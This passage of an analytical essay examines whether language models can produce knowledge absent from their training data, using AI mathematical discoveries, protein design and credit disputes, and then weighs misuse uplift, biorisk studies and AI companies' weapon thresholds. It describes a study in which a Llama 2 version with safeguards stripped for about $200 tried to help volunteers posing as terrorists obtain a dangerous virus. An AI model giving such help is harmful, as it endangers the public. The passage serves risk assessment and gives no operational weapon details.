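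A model may therefore still infer a fact that a filter has removed, if enough evidence for it remains. In the coin experiment, the models had plenty of tosses to learn from. If a filter had left only 20, even a perfect reasoner choosing between the 70 and 80 per cent coins would have been right only about 70 per cent of the time. Reducing the evidence that far is practical when it is confined to a few specialised papers, but much harder when it consists of ordinary textbook chemistry and biology, because developers want the model to have that knowledge.

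## Results that nobody had written down

In the experiments with code-named cities and filtered data, somebody already knew the missing facts. Producing an answer that nobody has worked out is a harder test. The clearest cases are in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or not and specialists usually know which problems are still open.

A problem listed as open may already have a published solution, so someone has to search the literature before concluding that the answer was absent from a model's training data. When people began giving ChatGPT the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, its first successes came from what Semafor's *AI solves tens of unsolved math problems* (2026) calls a "souped-up literature search". It found published solutions that the keepers of the list had missed. By February 2026, it had also constructed valid proofs of its own in at least two cases.

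### Proposing and checking

The early discoveries came from a loop in which a language model proposes candidate answers, a program checks and scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), applied this loop to the cap set problem.

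In the cap set problem, each point is a list of digits, and each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of three in every position. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. With two digits there are nine points, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Any fifth point would complete a line. For example, 22 forms a line with 00 and 11, because the digits in each position add up to 3. With eight digits there are 6,561 points, and nobody can try every combination of them.

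For FunSearch, the researchers wrote a program that goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the rule that sets the priorities. An obvious rule is to take the points without a 2 first. With eight digits, this gives 2^8, or 256, points, after which every remaining point completes a line. Mathematicians had already found a cap set of 496 points. FunSearch repeatedly prompted the model with some of its best earlier rules to get a better one, until one rule produced a cap set of 512 points.

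Any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can easily check the result by confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs, that the third point is not in the set. The largest known set had 496 points, so the model can't have copied this one from any source that specialists knew about. People supplied the surrounding program and the test, but the test could only score rules that the model had written.

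AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025, changes whole programs instead of a single rule. One of its early results was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, which are tables of numbers, with 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. A method from 1969 multiplies two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4-by-4 case with 49. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, also tested it without the evolutionary loop and, separately, with only a small language model. Both changes made the results worse, so the discoveries depended on the quality of the proposals as well as on the checking.

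A person has to set up the search by providing instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores each new version (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). Writing a good evaluator can be most of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not known to write down and finding scores that steered the search towards valid solutions.

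The gains at this stage were modest. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a team of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a member of the team, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work. The method also did not depend on a secret model. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

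### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

FunSearch stored its best rules in a database and left the language model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, and researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it better at using those it already has.

The main evidence for the second view comes from Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

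pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model's chances of solving them before and after reinforcement learning are as follows.

| | Chance per attempt, problem A | Chance per attempt, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the original model solves both problems and the trained one solves only the first. Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal across several model families and training methods, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The original models also gave a reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models wrote. The researchers concluded that the trained models' abilities came from the original models and could not exceed them. By contrast, training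 on a stronger model's output added new patterns of reasoning.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer by luck. The answers in one widely used mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also sound. On that measure, a trained model stayed ahead of the original on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. But guessing can't explain the results in programming, because a program has to pass its tests.

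Another reply is that the training was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles and science as well as mathematics and code. The trained model solved some kinds of puzzle that the original never solved, however many attempts it had. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a similar conclusion about training that follows a planned curriculum.

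Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether models can learn to combine skills. They taught a model invented operations on strings of letters, with meaningless names, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model learned to solve new pairs and could also solve some problems with three or more operations, which it had never practised. Ordinary training on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. The model already had the separate skills, but learning to combine them still added something new, since nearly every advance in mathematics also combines steps that people already knew how to take.

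Training can also let a model produce new answers by making it more reliable at steps it can already do. Suppose a solution needs 20 steps in a row, and a model gets each one right once in 256 attempts. Its chance of writing the whole solution is 2^−160. If training raises the chance at each step to 90 per cent, the chance of a full solution rises to about 12 per cent. Softmax gives every string some probability, so the model could in principle have written the solution before that training, but in practice it would never have done so.

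The dispute matters less for step 3 than it first appears, because if Yue and colleagues are right, the original model could already produce correct solutions to problems it had not seen. Their experiments also used the much weaker models of 2025, and companies don't publish the comparisons that would settle the question for current models.

### The mathematics of 2026

By the end of 2026, AI systems were solving famous problems as well as improving records. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That was more than the total from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were resolved in any year.

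In May, an OpenAI model disproved a roughly 80-year-old Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a counterexample that the company's Fable model had found to the Jacobian conjecture. Some mathematicians were unimpressed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, who thought the counterexample showed only that machines can check many polynomials quickly. Later results don't fit that explanation, because counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the 300 problems that djbinder ranked highest, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

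Several of the best-known proofs concern the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of a fluid. In one common form, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f an outside force such as a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations. For both sets of equations, mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. AI systems and the people working with them proved that it can in all four cases.

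| | With a smooth outside force | With no outside force |
|---|---|---|
| Euler equations | Buckmaster and Alpöge, September | OpenAI, September; Buckmaster, Alpöge and Coiculescu, November |
| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI, September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, November |

Tristan Buckmaster is a mathematician at New York University. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result resolves one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each problem.

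OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a search like the FunSearch loop, but on a far larger scale. Groups of AI agents received different versions of the problem. Some had to prove that the flow stays smooth, and others that it can blow up. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. The company then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and used its coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step.

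In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeros of a function that determines how evenly prime numbers are spread, and states that all the zeros that matter for this have real part 1/2. In October, an OpenAI model had proved that none has a real part above 7/8. That result implies that a standard formula for the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis lowers this limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, the limit falls from about 100 trillion to about 100 million.

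The training data contained many statements of the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians already believed, but no proof of it. An unreleased version of Claude had tried to find a proof earlier in the year and failed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), however, the model raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 per cent to 67.2 per cent.

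The successful proof is 17 million lines of Lean long, and independent groups confirmed that it is correct. Alpöge chose the approach, so some of the ideas came from the prompts, but Alpöge can't have supplied all of them. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Claude worked out key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. It also reports Alpöge's warning that the note's summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

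Computer scientists obtained new methods as well as proofs. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network with the least total length of links, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a way to find one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. This had been an open problem for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

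OpenAI's release of October 6 gives a better idea of how often such attempts succeed. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and published results on 372. OpenAI describes 63 per cent of those as full solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions to special cases. A typical result took about as much computing as three hours' use of the company's most expensive public chatbot. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the proofs. It has not said which problems its model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). This makes the model's limits hard to judge, but one clear success is enough to refute the claim that models cannot produce what nobody has written down.

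### How much the proofs reused

Many of the ideas behind the proofs were not new, as a defender of the four-step argument could point out. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams working on fluids relied heavily on a published method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa built a blow-up by adding infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth outside force, but the forces could add up to something that was not smooth.

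A simpler sum shows how this can happen:

sin(3x)/2 + sin(9x)/4 + sin(27x)/8 + …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the waves steepen faster than they shrink, and the complete sum has no finite slope at any point. The prize problem required a smooth force, so the AI systems helped find a way to build the layers that avoided this roughness.

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions. The trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that the model applied the trick, and two papers that used it, to problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative". His example partly supports both sides, since the trick was in the literature but nobody had seen that it would solve those problems.

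The two results on prime numbers may differ in how much they rely on familiar ideas. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof but thought at first glance that the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the full proof was new theory. Claude's explanation in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge chose not to release it, so mathematicians have to work from the code.

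Published methods may have supplied most of what the proof needed, but no paper on fluid flow before September 2026 proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up.

### When a laboratory has to do the checking

Outside mathematics, checking an answer often requires a measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes using general-purpose language models to design proteins that bind to chosen targets. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets, and about 11 per cent of the designs worked, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* report.

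The model and the laboratory contributed different things here. The model proposed sequences of which a useful share worked, which is much more than random strings of amino acids would achieve. But it could not tell in advance exactly which ones they were. For someone who knew only that 11 per cent would bind, each test supplied an average of about half a bit:

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.5

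The models produced the successful designs, and the measurements produced new facts, the test results. A list of working proteins therefore contains information from both sources and could not have come from the training text alone.

### Two disputes over credit

Some apparent discoveries may have come from unpublished work. Buckmaster and Alpöge spent the months before September working on the fluid equations, using several companies' models, including OpenAI's. On September 1, OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems, and it set its agents to work on the remaining ones.

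According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted the same method. Buckmaster found the coincidence suspicious because almost nobody else was trying to produce a blow-up with a smooth outside force. Buckmaster had also put drafts into OpenAI's coding tool and asked whether the company's model had trained on them, but has not claimed to know that it did.

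OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports a firmer denial from the company, which said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Those months matter most because the pair's breakthrough came in August.

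The similarity of method is weak evidence of copying, because both teams could read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. If a team working only from published papers had an even chance of choosing the forced version, and a team that had seen the drafts was certain to choose it, that choice would only double the odds of copying. OpenAI says it assigned groups of agents to every version of the problem. If so, the choice is even weaker evidence. OpenAI's first success was also on the unforced Euler equations, whereas Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the forced ones.

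The rumour did help, because it led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars of computing on problems it might otherwise have left alone. Hearing that a problem has been solved is also a good reason to keep trying. This information reached the agents through people's decisions about what to have them work on, not through the training data.

The other dispute concerns biology. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Rodríguez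 Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Here too, the two teams could have reached the same result separately. Organisms carry the enzyme system in their DNA, and anyone who searches the databases well enough may find it. The agents also read those databases while they worked, so the discovery didn't have to come from Claude's weights.

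The companies hold most of the evidence that could settle such disputes. The most direct test would be to search the training data for the drafts or conversations. The Week's *Proof* relays the writer Zeynep Tufekci's doubt about whether OpenAI could tell if its model had used the pair's work. If the records are incomplete, researchers could adapt the test that Cooper and colleagues used on Dan Brown's novels, comparing the probability that the model gives to Buckmaster's drafts with the probability it gives to similar drafts that can't have been in its training data. A much higher probability for Buckmaster's drafts would suggest that the model had trained on them. A similar probability would be less informative, because a model might learn an idea without memorising the wording.

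An unnecessary assumption or arbitrary constant that appears in both proofs would be stronger evidence than a shared method that they weren't produced independently, because people working separately probably wouldn't make the same unusual choice. To test whether the idea came from a prompt, outsiders would need the full instructions and the record of what each agent read. They could then remove the suspicious hint and run the search again, but repeating a search that cost millions of dollars is hardly practical. OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge a look at all its prompts.

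If OpenAI's model did learn from the drafts, its method would fit the repaired version of step 3, because the output would have depended on data the model had received. Even so, the drafts can't have contained the whole Navier–Stokes proof, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet found one. The suspicion has already changed how some people work. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report about Alessandro Masullo, who spent almost 12 years on a separate proof of the hypothesis. Masullo avoided AI, partly out of concern that a model might reuse the ideas without credit.

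### Where originality falls short

No program can check open-ended research ideas the way Lean checks proofs, and models have done less well with them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), however, Chenglei Si and colleagues had experts in natural language processing review research proposals without knowing which ones a model had written, and the experts rated the model's proposals as more novel than those by human researchers.

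That rating may depend more on what the reviewers had read than on the ideas themselves, because a reviewer can easily mistake an idea for a new one if they haven't read the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by models and asked them to look for similar existing work. The experts judged that 24 per cent of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one. The models had changed the wording and terminology, and automatic plagiarism detectors were inadequate for finding the copying. Some of the copied ideas had already passed expert review.

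Ideas can also seem better before anyone tries them. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned proposals. After the researchers finished, reviewers' scores fell much further for the models' ideas than for the human ones. Both studies, like Gupta and Pruthi's, used models that are now old.

Different models also tend to give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each. Most of the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Developers train their models on much of the same text and adjust them towards replies that people rate highly, which may explain some of the similarity.

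This sameness makes a search less effective. If ten attempts at a problem are independent and each has a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent. If all ten follow the same idea, the chance may be no better than 10 per cent. Designers of search systems therefore try to keep the candidates varied. AlphaEvolve can maintain separate populations of programs so that an early success doesn't displace every other approach, and OpenAI told its groups of agents to explore different approaches to Navier–Stokes before it let them share their findings.

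## Whether the claim, if true, would rule out help to malicious users

Somebody planning an attack doesn't need a model that makes discoveries, because instructions that have been in print for decades would be enough if they worked and the person could follow them. Step 4 of the four-step argument, that public data can give a malicious user nothing new, nevertheless makes novelty the test of danger.

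### Help compared with what?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with a model than with only the other resources they have. Suppose a beginner has a 2 per cent chance of completing a task with books and a search engine, and a 10 per cent chance with a model as well. The uplift is eight percentage points. For an expert whose chance was already 95 per cent, the same model can add at most five points. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the model, so checking whether the model's answers appear on the web is not enough to measure it.

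Even if a model could output only what its training data contains, it could still help malicious users, because that information may be new to them. Many library books explain how a common lock works, for example, but that explanation may be exactly what a burglar is missing.

The size of the uplift also depends on the baseline, or what the person would have used instead. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compares models with the internet and calls the difference "marginal risk". In some of their rules, OpenAI and Anthropic instead use a baseline from a fixed past date, such as the tools of 2021 or the AI models of 2023. A fixed date prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. If each of ten successive models raises the beginner's chance of success by one percentage point, a company that compares each model only with its predecessor will find a negligible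 uplift every time, even though the chance has risen from 2 to 12 per cent.

### "Public" and "available"

Written out in full, the argument that public data can't help an attacker has three premises:

1. The model's outputs contain only what was in its training data.
2. The training data are public.
3. Whatever is public is already available to the attacker.

If all three premises were true, the model would give no uplift. The first is false in several senses of "absent", and the second leaves out raters' judgements and anything else that developers collect privately. But the argument fails even if we grant both, because the third premise uses "available" in two senses. A document can be available in the sense that nothing stops a person from reading it, or in the sense that the person can benefit from it, which also requires finding it, recognising that it is the right one, understanding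 it and noticing its mistakes.

The only wiring diagram for an old motorcycle might be in a scanned Czech manual, with one label misprinted and the correction in a forum thread about a different motorcycle. All of this is public. A mechanic who reads Czech might finish the rewiring in an evening, while a beginner might never find the manual, or might find it and trust the misprint. A model that finds the diagram, translates it, explains the symbols and corrects the label adds nothing to human knowledge, but the beginner may not be able to get the motorcycle running without it.

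A more extreme case is a printed list of every number from 000000 to 999999. It contains the code to every six-digit safe, but a thief who has a copy still doesn't know which number to try. The web is much better organised than that list, but it contains conflicting versions of many instructions. If eight pages disagree and a reader has no idea which one is right, picking the right one takes 3 bits of information. An expert can supply those bits from experience, and a model may be able to supply them from other documents in its training data that conflict with the seven wrong pages.

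Small improvements in finding and checking facts have a larger combined effect when a task has many parts. Suppose a plan requires twelve facts, all public, and a beginner has an 80 per cent chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all twelve right is 0.8^12, or about 7 per cent. If help with searching and checking raises the chance for each fact to 95 per cent, the chance of getting all twelve right rises to 54 per cent.

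The data processing inequality doesn't save the third premise. Let X be the training text, Y the model's answer, W whatever the user wants to know and U what the user already knows. If the model works only from its training text and the user's prompt, then

I(W;Y|U) ≤ I(W;X|U)

The right-hand side is how much the whole training text would add to the user's knowledge. Nobody could read more than a tiny part of that text in a lifetime, so the theorem allows a model to tell people many things they don't know.

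The third premise also has false implications. If it were true, a chemistry student would gain nothing from a teacher who knew only published chemistry, and the early web would not have helped anyone who lived near a good library.

### The case for concern

People who worry about misuse often accept that the facts are public. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, told 17 volunteers to pretend to be terrorists, make their bad intentions obvious, and ask two versions of Meta's Llama 2 how to obtain a dangerous virus. The standard version almost always refused. The other version, which developers had modified for about $200 to remove its safeguards, nearly always tried to help. Within one to three hours, none of the volunteers had assembled everything they would have needed, though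 one came very close.

The researchers had confirmed beforehand that published sources contained enough information to map out several routes, and they do not claim that models provide information people couldn't get elsewhere. They argue that a model simplifies a complex subject, saves people from searching through many pages, and lets them find out quickly whether an idea is feasible. They add that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior".

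That last point is about how many people try, which a comparison of skill leaves out. If 100 people attempt something and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If a chatbot persuades another 100 equally capable people that the project is realistic, and they try too, the expected number doubles to 0.2, even though nobody has become better at it.

However, the experiment was a weak measure of uplift. Gopal and colleagues had no comparison group working with only a search engine. When the volunteers missed a key piece of information, the researchers asked the modified model for it themselves, and if they got it, they counted it as something the model could provide. They found that the model could guide a user along the easiest route in half an hour if the user could "recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". A user who can do that already has much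 of the expertise that the model is supposed to provide. The volunteers also lost considerable time to references that the models had invented. For a beginner in 2023, a model may have been no better than a search engine.

Gopal and colleagues were mainly predicting that later models would be more capable and make fewer such mistakes. Trials of later models can test that prediction, which an experiment on Llama 2 can't confirm.

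Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains more fully why an assistant differs from a search engine. It describes the internet as cluttered with contradictory and misleading material, and points out that a website can't help someone who runs into trouble partway through an unfamiliar process. A sufficiently advanced model could direct the person to reliable information, respond to problems as they arise, and analyse the person's own data. I find this the most persuasive part of the case, because it doesn't depend on any secret being in the training data. Advice on why an attempt failed draws on the user's description of the failure, which no training document contains.

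According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, OpenAI found that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. OpenAI therefore concentrates on detecting prolonged suspicious use and doesn't try to block every question that might be dangerous. This approach makes much more sense if the danger lies in sustained guidance than if it lies in a single secret fact, which one answer would reveal.

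### The case that information is not the obstacle

The best sceptical argument applies whether or not models can produce anything new. Peppin and colleagues reviewed the research available in 2024 and argued that getting information is only an early stage in a biological attack. The attacker must also obtain materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work, and release the agent successfully. Even state programmes with ample money and expertise have found parts of this hard. The reviewed studies measured only the planning stage, and those that compared models with the internet found no statistically significant uplift even at that stage.

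Peppin and colleagues also quote a US government commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. The commission's conclusion may have been right at the time, but its reason was the faulty third premise. The argument about the later stages is much stronger, because it would hold even if every answer were new.

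How strong it is depends on the numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a beginner has a 10 per cent chance of making a workable plan, then a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials, then a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The overall chance of success is one in 1,000.

| Situation | Plan | Materials | Laboratory | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner without a model | 10% | 20% | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
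| A model improves only the plan | 80% | 20% | 5% | 8 in 1,000 |
| The plan was already easy | 90% | 20% | 5% | 9 in 1,000 |
| A perfect plan, but no laboratory skill | 100% | 20% | 0% | 0 |

A better plan raises the overall chance of success even when a difficult later stage keeps that chance low. In the second row, the chance is eight times what it was, although the materials and the laboratory work are as hard as before. The model makes no difference only if the plan was already easy, as in the third row, or some later stage is practically impossible, as in the last. People who stress that everything is on the internet are claiming the first, and people who stress laboratory skill are often claiming the second. Either claim could be true of one group of malicious users and false of another.

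Both sides cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills for one kind of demanding laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues write that "only" 30,000 people have the skills and materials, as evidence of a high barrier. Gopal and colleagues write that "as many as" 30,000 researchers have the skills, and worry that models could help people outside that group find other routes.

### Skills that nobody writes down

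Much of the disagreement about the laboratory stage concerns tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. A baker can feel when dough is ready but would struggle to explain how in a recipe. Peppin and colleagues quote biosecurity researchers who think people commonly overlook how important tacit knowledge is.

For tacit knowledge, the claim that models can return only what was in their data would help the sceptics, because a skill that nobody has written down can't be in the data. But Anthropic uses "tacit knowledge" for two things. One is skill that is hard to put into words, such as noticing a slight change in appearance that shows when a reaction is ready. The other is received wisdom, such as a detail that experienced people know but leave out of the written procedure.

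A model may be able to work out some of the received wisdom. If a recipe never says to preheat the oven, but hundreds of people complain online about flat cakes from cold ovens, a model could infer the missing advice from the complaints. Manual skill still requires practice, though a model can explain what a beginner did wrong, which may reduce the amount needed.

There was little direct evidence on this when Anthropic wrote about it in 2025. In a 2024 pilot, eight people carried out basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Those with Claude did not do detectably better, but everyone did surprisingly well. A pilot this small, with such basic tasks, can't settle much. If beginners can manage with the internet alone, a model adds little to what they can do, but a lack of laboratory experience also protects the public less than the sceptics suppose.

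The same obstacles apply when a model does produce new ideas. A person without a laboratory could not have told which of GPT-6.2's protein designs worked. A published method can even be more useful to a beginner than a new idea, because it comes with evidence that it works. Peppin and colleagues make a similar distinction. They judge that only well-resourced teams with deep expertise in several technologies could create new pathogens, whereas some work with known ones requires much less skill and fewer resources.

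Even a completely unoriginal model could therefore give some malicious users a lot of uplift, while a highly original one could give most of them very little. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate threat, but said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the danger on the basis of their findings. They recommended that researchers study the whole sequence of stages as models improved.

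### Where companies set their thresholds

AI companies' safety rules also separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, has a threshold for each. A model reaches the non-novel threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. These include weapons that involve only what specialists already know.

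A model reaches the novel threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind. Under the policy, it would have to let a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from top programmes do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. The threshold concerns weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic had revised it in May to fit the threat more closely.

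So even the threshold for novel weapons compares the model with a specialist the team would otherwise have to hire, not with the model's training data. That specialist has also learned a great deal from published papers, and is valuable partly for knowing which of them matter.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has levels called High and Critical. OpenAI undertakes not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. As quoted in the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the High level for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Counterfactual assistance is uplift, which the framework measures against what novices could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

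OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, made the same distinction in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He said that models were not yet creating completely unknown biological threats, and that the company was more worried about people replicating things that experts already knew about. For cyberattacks, however, one way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies" against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

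Anthropic's latest assessment, its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, treats the model as able to help with non-novel weapons, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, but not as reaching the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

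In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on research problems. Anthropic found the model highly capable at reviewing literature and at computational analysis, but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", as it tended to overestimate the originality of small variations on existing work. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Even so, graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, and most participants thought they could not have finished without it in the 16 hours allowed.

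Those estimates and opinions are weaker evidence than a comparison with teams working without the model would be. They fit the distinction between the two kinds of help, since Mythos 5.2 seems to have saved people a lot of time with existing knowledge but to have judged new ideas badly.

A model below the higher threshold can still help experts. In June, Anthropic also placed an earlier model, Mythos 5, below that threshold, but called the judgment much less clear than before and thought that a version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic now releases one underlying model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

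These decisions show what Anthropic considers dangerous, but they don't prove that its models have given anyone dangerous help. Anthropic described the stricter protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift. The higher threshold has the opposite problem, since a model might cross it unnoticed. Thezvi agreed with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but wanted to know what result would have changed it, and doubted that this way of testing would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

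## How much models have helped in trials and in real attacks

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing two groups. Researchers usually assign participants at random, giving one group a model as well as the internet and the other only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and graders score the work, ideally without knowing which group produced it. If the groups are large enough, random assignment spreads talent and experience fairly evenly between them, so a clear difference in scores probably comes from the model.

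Most trials have been small. Suppose a beginner has a 5 per cent chance of completing a task and a model doubles that to 10 per cent. With ten people in each group, there is about a one in five chance that nobody in either group succeeds, in which case the trial will show no difference.

Trials on dangerous subjects also rely on substitutes. Researchers can't have volunteers make a weapon, so they ask for a written plan, which might fail in practice, or for harmless laboratory work that calls for similar skills. The participants are often beginners, and an expert may do more with the same model. By the time the researchers publish, the models they tested are usually out of date.

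### Written plans in 2024 and 2025

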